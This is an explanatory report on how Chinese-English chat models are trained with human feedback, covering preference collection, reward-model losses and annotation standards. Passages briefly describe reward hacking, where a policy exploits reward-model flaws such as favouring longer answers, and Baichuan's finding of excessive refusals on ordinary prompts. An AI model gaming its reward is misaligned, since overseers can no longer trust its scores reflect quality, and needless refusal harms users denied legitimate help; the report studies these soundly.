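# Aligning Chinese-English language models with human feedback: what industrial teams have reported

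## How human feedback trains a chat model, and which teams have described it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and developers then train the chat model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Chinese companies that build chat models for Chinese and English users adopted this procedure from OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022. Two of these companies have described the whole procedure. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) covers the work of Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on ChatGLM, a free chatbot. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers the models of Baichuan, which worked with Peking University. Newer models have long overtaken the ones in both papers, but developers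 have since written much less about the human part of the training.

### From base model to reward model

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, without any human judgement of its answers, adjusting its parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The model in *GLM-4.5* (2025) was pretrained on 23 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it may follow a question with more questions as easily as with an answer. To correct this, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model on prompts paired with good answers, again by next-token prediction. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model.

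More example answers could in principle keep improving the SFT model, but they are expensive. Hou and colleagues argue that as a model gets better, it becomes harder to find people who can write answers worth imitating, whereas people can still tell which of two answers is better. Lin and colleagues found the same limit in expert and creative tasks, where they thought it unrealistic to expect annotators to write high-quality text every time.

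To collect comparisons, the teams show an annotator a prompt and two answers, and the annotator marks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the label together form a preference pair. One of Zhipu's sample prompts is a request for a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of under 5,000. An annotator will probably choose an itinerary that keeps to the budget over one that ignores it. Zhipu asked its annotators to weigh helpfulness and safety and then decide on overall quality. Baichuan's annotators ranked several answers at once, which yields several pairs.

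Training requires far more judgements than people can supply, and the reward model fills in for them. Zhipu's starts as a copy of the SFT model and puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. What ties these numbers to human choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. If r_w is the score of one answer and r_l the score of the other, the probability that a person prefers the answer with score r_w is

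P = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores the itinerary within the budget at 1.2 and the other at 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the itinerary within the budget 73% of the time. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the itinerary within the budget and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

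The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would fit the annotator's choice equally well, so a single score is a poor measure of how good an answer is, and a worse one when the prompts differ. To correct for this, Zhipu subtracts the score of a stored answer to the same prompt, and Baichuan collects absolute ratings along with the rankings. The formula also gives each answer one number, so it cannot represent circular preferences, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Hou and colleagues discard such cycles from their data.

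### Training the policy

Researchers call the chat model the policy while it trains for reward. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers to prompts, and receives the reward model's scores. With nothing else in the objective, training would favour whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model has misjudged. The teams therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the SFT model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is

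r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model assigns to it, and β controls the size of the penalty for departing from the SFT model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the KL penalty its name. If the policy is four times as likely as the SFT model to write an answer, the logarithm is 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's score by about 0.14. Setting β to zero removes the penalty, while a very large β keeps the policy very close to the SFT model.

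Hou and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model only approximates human preference and can be wrong. They add that the penalty keeps training stable. Baichuan uses the same objective, and both teams add another term to protect abilities the model had before preference training. Zhipu has since dropped the penalty when training on reasoning problems, and *GLM-5* (2026) gives faster improvement as the reason.

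Several algorithms optimise this objective. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples new answers from the current policy and shifts the policy, in limited steps, towards answers whose reward exceeds a learned value estimate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reward score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β · log(π/π₀) and trains the policy on stored preference pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't need to sample new answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples new answers as PPO does but replaces the value estimate with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. If three answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first answer more likely and the third less likely, and does not push the second in either direction.

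Zhipu tried PPO and DPO, and Baichuan chose GRPO after comparing it with PPO. Such choices depend partly on computing requirements. Hou and colleagues report that PPO for a 32-billion-parameter model requires 8 or 16 servers, each with eight A100 graphics processors, for two to three days.

Whatever the algorithm, a policy trained this way can learn reward hacking, in which it gains reward by exploiting flaws in the reward signal without giving better answers. For example, it may write longer answers because the reward model scores them higher even when they are no better.

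### The teams and what they have disclosed

Zhipu's April 2024 paper deals almost entirely with preference training. Hou and colleagues describe how they chose prompts, instructed annotators, and trained the reward model and the policy at two model sizes. They also report which abilities the chatbot lost in the process, and how people and an automatic judge compared the result with the SFT model.

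Baichuan's report followed in October 2024. Lin and colleagues present it as the industry's first comprehensive account of alignment. The claim holds for breadth, since the report covers prompt selection, supervised fine-tuning, merging several trained models into one, training data for mathematics, code and tool use, and a separate model that adds helpful instructions to the user's prompt before the chat model receives it. It discusses preference training in only a few passages, and Zhipu's earlier paper covers the reward model and the policy in more depth.

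Both teams include company and university researchers. Of the eleven people on Hou's team, nine list Tsinghua as an affiliation, and five of those also list Zhipu. Of the twenty-five on Lin's team, twenty belong to Baichuan and five to Peking University. In both cases the company owns the product and the university contributes researchers, so neither paper is an outside study of a commercial model.

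Zhipu's later reports cover whole models and give human feedback only a few paragraphs. *GLM-4.5*, also from Zhipu and Tsinghua, describes it under general reinforcement learning. Annotators still compare answers to train a reward model, but its scores are now combined with fixed rules and the judgements of other models. The developers report using roughly 5,000 prompts in this stage, but not how many comparisons they used to train the reward model. In *GLM-5*, experts also write answers that serve as examples of style, because training on machine-written text alone tends to make answers verbose and formulaic.

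DeepSeek has written less about human preferences and has also moved away from them. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the developers had the model assess its own answers to open-ended questions and took a vote over several assessments. They used no neural reward model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which followed in January 2025 and trained on tasks with rule-based rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces that work as a case study, quotes their reason, a fear of reward hacking in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has a single paragraph on tasks whose answers no program can check. For these tasks, the developers replace the usual reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it. The policy itself serves as this reward model. The developers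 write that a small and varied set of human annotations is enough, but they do not give its size.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops the InternLM models, is a research institute, but most other developers of Chinese-English chat models are companies, including Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao), Moonshot (Kimi), Skywork and the social-media firm Xiaohongshu. In Baichuan's report, Lin and colleagues applied their own procedure to Alibaba's base model Qwen2-72B and compared the result with the chat version Alibaba had released. This compares the two companies' whole procedures from the same starting point, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences.

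The shorter accounts have at least two possible causes. One is that the method has partly changed, since developers no longer need an annotator's opinion where a program can check a mathematical solution or run a piece of code. The other is commercial secrecy, and Lin and colleagues complain that companies treat alignment as a proprietary secret. The change of method is explicit for DeepSeek-V4. Human comparisons still train a reward model for GLM-4.5, so a missing number there may reflect either cause.

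### Two languages in pretraining, mostly one in annotation

The term "bilingual" fits these models' pretraining data better than their preference data. Most of the pretraining documents in *GLM-4.5* are English and Chinese web pages, with a smaller collection in other languages. A model pretrained on such data can hold a conversation in both languages before anyone compares its answers to collect preference data.

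Hou and colleagues say their human-feedback pipeline for ChatGLM focuses particularly on Chinese, and they tested its effect on Chinese questions. Their guidelines for annotators mention English mainly as a fault, when an answer mixes it into Chinese without being asked to. They report no separate test of whether preference training improved ChatGLM's answers to English users.

Baichuan kept only Chinese and English prompts for its preference data because its annotators could handle only those languages. Most of its own annotations are Chinese, so Lin and colleagues added four open preference datasets (hh-rlhf, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and SHP), which they describe as data in other languages, though all four are mainly English. Baichuan's reward model therefore learned about English answers partly from judges whom Baichuan had neither hired nor instructed, and whose standards may differ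 from those of its Chinese annotators. For this reason, an improvement measured in one language is weak evidence of an improvement in the other.

### Evidence from the developers themselves

Nearly everything known about these pipelines comes from the people who built them, and outsiders can check only some of it. Hou and colleagues had annotators compare ChatGLM's answers to 400 of the team's own Chinese instructions before and after preference training, and they also measured the reward model's accuracy on an internal set. Baichuan's main measure of user experience is the share of answers that meet every criterion on its internal test sets. Lin and colleagues had third-party product experts score the answers, which removes one source of bias, but they do not state how many questions the experts scored, and the model, Baichuan-Instruct, is internal. Neither team released the preference pairs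 it collected, so no one else can retrain the reward models or look for errors in the labels.

Public tests help, but some have ties to the teams that report results on them. Zhipu also used AlignBench, an open set of 683 Chinese questions with GPT-4 judging the answers, but the benchmark's code is in the repository of a Tsinghua group that works with Zhipu. Baichuan reports results on widely used outside benchmarks and on three that its own researchers contributed to.

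To find out which training step produced an improvement, researchers can run an ablation, in which they remove one component and repeat the training with everything else unchanged. Hou and colleagues did this for the stored answer whose score they subtract from the reward, but they publish no such test for their method against length bias or for the extra loss meant to preserve earlier abilities. Lin and colleagues give benchmark differences between GRPO and PPO, but on the effect of using absolute ratings in their reward model, they say only that the reward model became more robust. Their figures for user experience, gains of 17 to 28 percentage points depending on the task, compare the model before and after all their optimisations together. They released the weights of one model, Llama3-PBM-Nova-70B, so outsiders can test how it answers. Without the intermediate versions, however, outsiders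 cannot work out how much of its behaviour came from preference training and how much from the fine-tuning before it.

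## Collecting preference data

Before training a reward model, a team has to choose prompts, decide which answers to compare, and combine several people's choices into consistent labels. Zhipu, Baichuan and the social-media company Xiaohongshu have each described how they did this. They differ most in how much of the judging they gave to other models.

### One prompt and two answers at Zhipu

Hou and colleagues based their prompts on the demands of real applications. They sorted the prompts by intention and made sure each category had enough of them, so that common requests would not crowd out rare ones. They do not publish the categories, but the request for a trip to Beijing might fall under planning.

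A classifier then scored each prompt on whether its intention was clear, ambiguous or totally unclear, whether its meaning was clear, guessable or incomprehensible, and whether it was answerable or beyond what a model can do. The Beijing request passes on all three. "The gentleman attended the meeting, dressed in formal attire" is a clear sentence, but it fails on intention because the user doesn't say what to do with it. "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" fails on meaning, and a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number is unanswerable because no model can predict it. Simple rules also removed prompts too short to be informative. Hou and colleagues used the prompts that passed for both the reward model and the policy.

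This filter removes vague and unanswerable prompts, which people do send to chatbots. A good reply to them asks what the user meant or admits that the answer is unknowable. If annotators never compare answers to such prompts, the reward model has little chance to learn that these replies are good. Xiaohongshu's guidelines, by contrast, tell annotators to credit an answer that asks for clarification when the instruction is unclear.

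An annotator received each prompt that passed, along with two answers. Hou and colleagues say in their introduction that the SFT model wrote both answers, but in their detailed description they report using various chat models and sampling settings, because the reward model would later have to score many kinds of answers. The detailed account is probably the accurate one, since they give a reason for it.

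Zhipu counted an answer as helpful if it met every requirement in the prompt, gave accurate and valuable information, and was logically consistent and fluent. For example, an itinerary that goes over the traveller's budget misses a requirement, and one that includes a museum on a day it's closed is inaccurate. Annotators judged safety by looking for harmful or toxic content and anything that might provoke controversy. Zhipu trained the reward model only on their overall choices, so the labels don't show whether an answer lost because it was less helpful or less safe. Hou and colleagues describe no rule for cases where helpfulness and safety conflict.

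Zhipu then removed ties and cycles. Ties can't be used with the Bradley-Terry loss, which requires one answer to be preferred over the other. A cycle requires at least three answers to the same prompt, so Zhipu must have compared more than one pair for some prompts, even though each annotator saw only two answers at a time.

The final dataset has 221,866 comparisons. The average dialogue has 2.4 turns, with 314.1 tokens of earlier conversation, 104.1 tokens in the prompt and 267.7 in each answer, so an annotator read about 950 tokens per comparison on average. Hou and colleagues do not report how many annotators they employed, how many different prompts the comparisons cover, or how many comparisons they threw away. They name detailed criteria as the project's first lesson because, they say, the criteria made preferences more reliable and consistent, but they report no measurement of the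 improvement.

### Baichuan's screening before human ranking

Baichuan does more to sort prompts before annotators see them. Lin and colleagues use a classifier built on the company's 13-billion-parameter model to label every prompt by required ability, attributes, domain, language, difficulty and number of constraints. The classifier reached 90% accuracy on their evaluation set, against 81% for BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The system uses the labels to send each prompt to annotators who specialise in that type of task.

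Baichuan's team also scored prompts for quality. They sorted prompts into 20 groups, picked 30 from each group as reference points, and had several language models compare the other prompts with these for clarity, practicality, complexity and novelty. They then trained a smaller scoring model on the results. For preference data, they dropped prompts that were simple, meaningless, dependent on current events or beyond the model's abilities. Zhipu's filter mostly removes prompts that cannot be answered well, while Baichuan's also removes prompts so easy that good models would give much the same answer.

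Baichuan sampled five answers to each remaining prompt from its three most advanced models. Lin and colleagues do not say whether this means five from each model or five in total. They set the sampling temperature to 1, so the models drew each token from their unaltered probabilities. A lower temperature would have favoured the most likely tokens and made the answers more alike. They excluded only very unlikely tokens, by limiting each draw to the 50 most likely and, within those, to tokens that together make up 99% of the probability.

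A filter then removed answers that were too similar according to ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences two texts share. This adds variety and helps identify prompts that the models already answer well, because their answers to such prompts tend to converge.

Next came screening by an LLM judge, for which the team wrote three kinds of instruction:

- For open tasks such as writing, the judge gives each answer an absolute score.
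- For mathematics and reasoning, it compares two answers and decides whether they follow a similar line of thought to the same result.
- Where the dataset includes a reference answer, it scores each answer against that reference.

Lin and colleagues removed prompts whose answers the judge scored all high or all nearly the same, and sent the rest to annotators. This reserves paid annotation time for prompts whose answers are worth comparing. But the judge's errors also affect the human data, because if it gives equal scores to two answers that a person would easily tell apart, no person compares them. For some mathematics and reasoning prompts with reference answers, the team found the judge's scores good enough and used them without human ranking.

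A full ranking of five answers gives ten preference pairs. Besides ranking the answers, Baichuan's annotators scored each one for helpfulness, fluency and safety, and the team used these absolute scores in the reward model's loss. Separate scores keep safety distinct from helpfulness, which Zhipu's single choice does not. Annotators also highlighted factual and logical errors and wrote a note on each. If every answer to a prompt scored low, someone rewrote one to bring it up to standard, and the rewritten answer could also be used for supervised fine-tuning.

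### Why Baichuan borrowed English comparisons

Baichuan's annotators worked only in Chinese and English, and mostly in Chinese, so Lin and colleagues added the four open preference datasets. Unlike Baichuan's own data, two of these sets, hh-rlhf and SHP, have no absolute scores, so the reward model can learn from them only which answer is better, not how good either one is. UltraFeedback's judgements come from a language model, not from people. The most detailed human labels in the mixture are therefore mainly in Chinese.

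There is some evidence that preference data in one language can help train a reward model to judge answers in another. When Xiaohongshu's researchers trained reward models on open datasets and tested them on Chinese answers, the best English dataset produced a better model than the best Chinese one. The Chinese datasets were small or narrow, however, and a gain on Chinese answers does not show that Baichuan's mixture taught its reward model to judge English ones. Lin and colleagues do not publish the number of comparisons from each source or a test without the English data.

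### Xiaohongshu's three-way comparisons

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Xiaohongshu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built two Chinese-language preference datasets. People labelled all of CheemsBench, which is used to test reward models. The training dataset, CheemsPreference, combines human labels with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Their account of the human work is the most detailed of the three. The team had 29 full-time annotators, each with a bachelor's degree. They scored answers from 0 to 5 on harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness, compared tied answers directly, and then ranked all the answers. Answers in any language but Chinese scored 0. Annotators could use whatever tools they needed to check facts, and each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day.

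For each prompt, the researchers collected five answers from various models and set up five tasks, each with three neighbouring answers. Different annotators worked on the tasks independently. Five such groups are possible only if the order wraps around, so answers A to E would be grouped as ABC, BCD, CDE, DEA and EAB. These groups cover all ten possible pairs, five of them twice.

Independent annotators will sometimes contradict one another. Suppose four of them give rankings consistent with the order A, B, C, D, E, but the annotator with D, E and A ranks them D, A, E. The labels then place A above B, B above C, C above D, and D above A, so no single ranking can satisfy them all.

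Wen and colleagues' algorithm represents each answer as a point and each preference as an arrow from the better answer to the worse one. When arrows form a cycle, it merges all the answers in the cycle into a single point, on the assumption that they are of similar quality. An "equal" label becomes two arrows in opposite directions, so the algorithm merges those answers too. When no cycles remain, it builds the ranking from the top, each time taking the points that no remaining arrow leads to. In the example, A, B, C and D share first place and E comes last.

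Merging guarantees a consistent ranking, but it can discard a lot of information. In the example, the one dissenting judgement reduces the number of preference pairs from ten to four, in which A, B, C and D each beat E. The lost pairs include B over C, on which two annotators had agreed. CheemsBench has 2,492 prompts with five answers each, which makes 24,920 possible pairs. Of these, 17,600 (71%) have a winner. The rest are ties, either because annotators judged the answers equal or because the algorithm merged them.

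### Using human labels to filter GPT-4o's

Human annotators labelled 3,260 of the prompts in CheemsPreference, producing 37,618 comparisons. If each annotator completed 40 three-way tasks a day, with five tasks per prompt, the whole team would have needed about 14 working days, not counting second opinions or review. GPT-4o labelled 27,861 prompts, producing 332,370 comparisons. At the same pace, the annotators would have needed about 120 working days to label those prompts.

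GPT-4o compared every possible pair of answers to a prompt, using criteria that depended on the type of task. Wen and colleagues put the answers in random order, because a language model's choice can depend on which answer comes first. GPT-4o's labels still contained circular preferences, so they trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to filter GPT-4o's. They do not state their exact rule, but they report that the filtered labels form a consistent partial ranking. Keeping only the preferences that agree with the order of the reward model's scores would remove every cycle, because scores cannot represent circular preferences.

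They then balanced the data for length. They split the pairs by whether the preferred answer was longer or shorter, and removed pairs from the larger group. Zhipu balances its pairs similarly, but separately for small and large differences in length.

To measure how much each source and each step contributed, Wen and colleagues trained reward models from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on different versions of the data. The overall score below is the average of two measures on CheemsBench, the share of pairs the reward model orders correctly and the share of prompts for which it orders every pair correctly. RewardBench is an outside benchmark in English.

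| Training labels | CheemsBench overall | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.647 | 0.897 |
| GPT-4o, unprocessed | 0.549 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o, length-balanced | 0.571 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 0.632 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4o, filtered and length-balanced | 0.634 | 0.917 |
| Human and processed GPT-4o | 0.657 | 0.919 |

On CheemsBench, training on the human labels gave a higher score than training on almost nine times as many GPT-4o labels. Filtering the GPT-4o labels closed most of the gap, raising their score from 0.549 to 0.632. Length balancing helped on its own but added only 0.002 after filtering. Training on both human and GPT-4o labels scored 0.010 higher than training on the human labels alone. Wen and colleagues report only one training run for each version, so differences as small as these last two could be due to chance.

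Human labels do better on CheemsBench partly because people followed the same protocol to label the benchmark and the human part of CheemsPreference, so a reward model trained on those labels learns the standards used to score it. On RewardBench, the model trained on filtered GPT-4o labels scored 0.909 and the one trained on human labels scored 0.897. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the human set being smaller and covering fewer kinds of prompt. The filtered labels also depend on human judgement, because the filter learned from people. The ablation is good evidence for using a modest number of human labels to clean up a larger machine-labelled set, but it does not show how human and GPT-4o labels would compare in equal numbers.

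Wen and colleagues also compared human and GPT-4o labels on the CheemsBench prompts by measuring how often the original labels conflicted with the final ranking. On prompts from open datasets, the rate was 20.0% for human labels and 25.9% for GPT-4o. On instructions from real users, it was 21.6% and 31.7%. Part of the difference may come from the format, because an annotator who ranks three answers together cannot produce a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) within that group, whereas a model that judges each pair separately can.

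GPT-4o tended to choose the later answer, while people showed no clear preference for either position. Both favoured the longer answer when it was moderately longer, but people tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large. Wen and colleagues describe these tendencies as mild. They do not report whether GPT-4o favoured its own answers, some of which it judged.

### What Chinese standards require of annotators

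China's standards bodies have also set requirements for this work. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the first in February 2024, a little over a month before Zhipu's paper. Baichuan and Zhipu both helped draft the document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It requires companies to train and examine annotators, retest them regularly, and suspend those who fall short. Companies must also give annotators adequate time for each task and may not let the same person both label and review within one task.

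The committee distinguishes functional labels, which teach a model to perform tasks, from safety labels, which teach it to avoid harmful output. Companies need separate written rules for each. They check a sample from every batch of functional labels, but at least one reviewer must approve every item labeled for safety.

Two national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654, keeps most of these provisions, but not the one on adequate time. *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), numbered GB/T 45674, defines preference annotation as scoring or ranking answers to the same prompt. It also adds an arbitrator, who settles disagreements between annotators and must record each decision, and a supervisor, who spot-checks everyone's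 work.

GB/T 45674 recommends that safety labels make up at least 3% of a dataset, with at least 200 for each type of risk. The general standard lists 31 types, so a full set would need at least 6,200 safety labels. In a dataset as large as ChatGLM's, 3% would be 6,656, so the two recommendations result in about the same number. Within the standard, it is mandatory for the company to discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety labels fail review.

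In a safety preference pair, the preferred answer must avoid the listed risks and respond reasonably to the prompt. In one of the standard's sample pairs, a user asks how to download pirated software. The preferred answer declines, cites copyright law and suggests legal alternatives, while the rejected one offers download links. In another, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine. The preferred answer explains why this is physically impossible, while the rejected one gives instructions. This pair counts as a safety example because the listed risks include content that grossly contradicts accepted science.

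The list begins with content that violates core socialist values, such as incitement to subvert state power, and also covers discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who translated a draft of GB/T 45674, point out in *Cybersecurity Technology* that safety in this sense includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Xiaohongshu's guidelines make adherence to core socialist values part of harmlessness. Annotators of the English datasets that Baichuan borrowed may therefore also have applied different standards for what counts as a safe answer.

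Training on safety labels can also make a model refuse too often. Lin and colleagues found that prompts about safety, recent events or the model's own functions easily led to excessive refusals, and they strictly limited the share of refusals in their data. To address this problem, the State Administration for Market Regulation's general standard requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and those plainly meant to elicit illegal content, but to answer all others.

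It is hard to tell how closely companies follow these rules. CSET's translators say it is unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, given how quickly Chinese developers release new models. Zhipu and Baichuan published their accounts before the national standards existed, and neither account describes a separate reviewer for safety labels.

### How often annotators agree

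Neither Hou and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues publish a rate of agreement between annotators. Wen and colleagues come closest, reporting that at Xiaohongshu two people labelled each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. If they differed, they discussed the case using the guidelines, and passed serious disagreements to other teams and finally to the algorithm developers. One team then checked 30% of the labels and another team checked a further 30%, with known answers mixed in to test the reviewers.

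However, the 90% is a requirement, and Wen and colleagues do not report how often two annotators agreed before they talked. The conflict rate of 20% to 22% in CheemsBench measures disagreement between labels and a merged ranking, not between two annotators. GB/T 45674 sets no minimum agreement rate, but a company could calculate its own rate from the arbitration records the standard calls for.

The agreement rate between annotators limits how accurate a reward model can appear. If every pair has one truly better answer and each annotator independently picks it with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When they agree 90% of the time, p is about 0.95, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 95% of one annotator's labels. When they agree 70% of the time, p is about 0.82, and the same model would match only about 82%.

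## Training the reward model

A preference pair shows a reward model which of two answers is better, but not by how much. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores, so their size matters as well as their order. The Bradley-Terry loss only partly constrains their size, and several Chinese developers have added terms to the loss to control it.

### Scores with no fixed zero

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to both of the earlier itinerary scores, 1.2 and 0.2, would not change the loss. The amount added can also differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the reward model scores two solutions to a mathematics problem at 1.2 and 0.2, and two poems at 6.2 and 5.2, and orders both pairs correctly. The loss is the same for each pair, even though the worse poem scores 4 points more than the better solution.

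The loss also doesn't limit the gap between two scores. If annotators always choose the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10.

Hou and colleagues saw the scores of ChatGLM's reward model fluctuate substantially during training. Scores also differed widely within and between tasks, partly because of the style and length of the answers. They concluded that a high score is not reliable evidence of a good answer unless one also considers the prompt and the task.

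### Pulling scores towards zero

To steady the scores, Zhipu added a second term to the loss for each pair:

r_w² + r_l².

The term penalises scores far from zero. It is 1.48 for the two itineraries and would be 65.48 if both scores were 5 higher. With the gap held at 1, the term is smallest when the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. Among scores that fit a choice equally well, those centred on zero therefore get the smallest penalty. The term also stops the gap from widening forever, because beyond some point a wider gap adds more to the penalty than it takes off the rest of the loss.

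The gap at which training stops depends on the weight of the term, which Hou and colleagues do not publish. For a single pair on which annotators always agree, a weight of 0.01 would stop training at a gap of about 3.4, where the reward model predicts the annotators' choice with 97% probability. A weight of 1 would stop it at a gap of 0.4, where the probability is 60%. Smaller gaps also make the reward weaker relative to the KL penalty when the policy is trained.

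Wen and colleagues adopted Zhipu's term for their Chinese reward model. Their published formula averages the term over all the answers and gives it a weight of 1. If they trained with the formula as printed, the gap between the two scores in an isolated pair would stop growing at about 0.7. Small gaps need not reduce accuracy, which depends only on which score is higher. Their best reward model correctly orders 86% of the CheemsBench pairs from open datasets and 83% of those from real users' instructions.

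Neither team reports training a reward model without the term, so its benefit is unmeasured. It is also limited in principle because it pulls the scores for every prompt towards zero, whether the answers are good or bad. If one prompt has two excellent poems as answers and another has two wrong solutions, the term still favours scores around zero for all four. Zhipu deals with the remaining differences between prompts during policy training by subtracting the score of a stored answer.

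### Pulling scores towards human ratings

Lin and colleagues at Baichuan were concerned about the spacing of the reward model's scores. They point out that a model can rank three answers correctly and still score a bad answer closer to a perfect one than to another bad one.

Suppose one reward model scores a perfect answer at 4, a bad one at 3 and a worse one at 0, while another scores them at 4, 1 and 0. The score gaps within the three pairs are 1, 3 and 4 for the first model and 3, 1 and 4 for the second. If each pair appears once in the data, the total Bradley-Terry loss is 0.38 for both, so the loss does not favor either model.

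If the reward model scores a perfect answer 4, a bad one 3 and a worse one 0, the policy gains 3 points by replacing the worse answer with the bad one, but only 1 more by replacing the bad answer with the perfect one. It can therefore earn most of the available reward with answers that are still bad. Lin and colleagues warn that such spacing encourages the policy to find shortcuts to a high reward.

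Baichuan therefore trains on the absolute scores that its annotators gave each answer, as well as on their rankings. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(r_w − r_l) + α · [ (r_w − s_w)² + (r_l − s_l)² ].

Here s_w and s_l are the annotators' scores for the preferred and rejected answers, normalised to a common scale, and α sets the weight of the added term. If the annotators scored the three answers 4, 1 and 0 on that scale, a reward model that gave the bad answer 3 instead of 1 would have a squared error of 4 for it. The human scores also fix the zero point of the reward scale, since adding 5 to every score from a model that matched the annotators would raise each squared error from 0 to 25. Zhipu's term is the special case in which every human score is zero.

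Lin and colleagues set α to zero for pairs from hh-rlhf and SHP, the open datasets without absolute scores, so the loss does not fix the zero point or the spacing of the scores for those pairs. The reward model may still apply to them some of the scale it learned from Baichuan's own data, but the team does not report whether it does.

A reward model can also learn something about how far apart to score answers from comparisons alone, if several people judge each pair. If 98% of annotators prefer the perfect answer to the bad one, and 60% prefer the bad answer to the worse one, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest with score gaps of 3.9 and 0.4. With one label per pair, or after a team has resolved every disagreement, most of this information is lost. Even with many judges, the gap measures how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. For example, nearly everyone may prefer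 the version of a letter without a spelling mistake, though the two are almost equally useful.

Absolute scores are harder to collect than comparisons because annotators must share a standard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, acknowledge that scoring answers singly has proved more effective for language models acting as judges. They kept to comparisons because they used both people and language models as annotators and could not hold them to a shared standard. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, constrain the gap between two answers' scores without ratings, using the ratio of the answers' lengths and the similarity of their content. They report that this improves the policy. Such a constraint is easy to compute, but it can't detect a small change that ruins an answer, such as a wrong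 digit in a calculation.

Another reason Lin and colleagues added the term was overfitting. They found that a reward model trained on the Bradley-Terry loss alone can learn peculiarities of its training pairs that do not hold for other pairs, even before it has gone through the data once.

### One reward model for several standards

Using a single score also implies a single standard of quality. A terse answer may be a good summary but a poor reply to someone who wants advice, and the most helpful answer to a dangerous request may be the least safe. Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Shanghai AI Laboratory instead used one reward model, with a different system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) for each type of preference.

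The laboratory trained this conditional reward model on up to 2.4 million preference pairs, covering dialogue, articles, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output. During policy training, developers gave the reward model the system prompt for the relevant domain before it scored an answer. The policy did not receive this prompt, so it had to learn from the reward which standard applied.

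The developers compared 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on mixed data with and without these system prompts. The figures are the percentages of test pairs that each model ordered correctly.

| Test set | Without system prompts | With system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful (base) | 73.26 | 75.10 |
| Anthropic, helpful (online) | 64.45 | 66.98 |
| Anthropic, harmless | 72.48 | 73.19 |
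| OpenAI, summaries | 68.25 | 75.37 |
| Stanford SHP, Reddit replies | 69.24 | 75.76 |
| OpenAI PRM800K, mathematics | 72.11 | 77.18 |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points on summaries, Reddit replies and mathematics, and by less than 3 on ordinary conversation. This fits the idea that system prompts help most where a dataset has its own standard. They may also help the reward model recognise a particular dataset and its annotators' habits, which would be less useful on new requests. The method also depends on developers choosing the right system prompt for each request during policy training.

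The laboratory changed the loss as well. If P is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice, the loss for a pair is

−[1 − 2 · max(0, P − ½)]² · log P.

The factor in brackets is 1 whenever the reward model ranks the pair wrongly, so the loss on those pairs is unchanged. When P is 0.73, the squared factor reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.09, and when P is 0.95, to 1% of its usual value. The factor is meant to keep a large number of easy pairs from dominating training. It also weakens the incentive to widen gaps between answers already in the right order.

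Another term keeps each score r between −5 and 5:

−[log(r + 5) + log(5 − r)], with a weight of 0.02.

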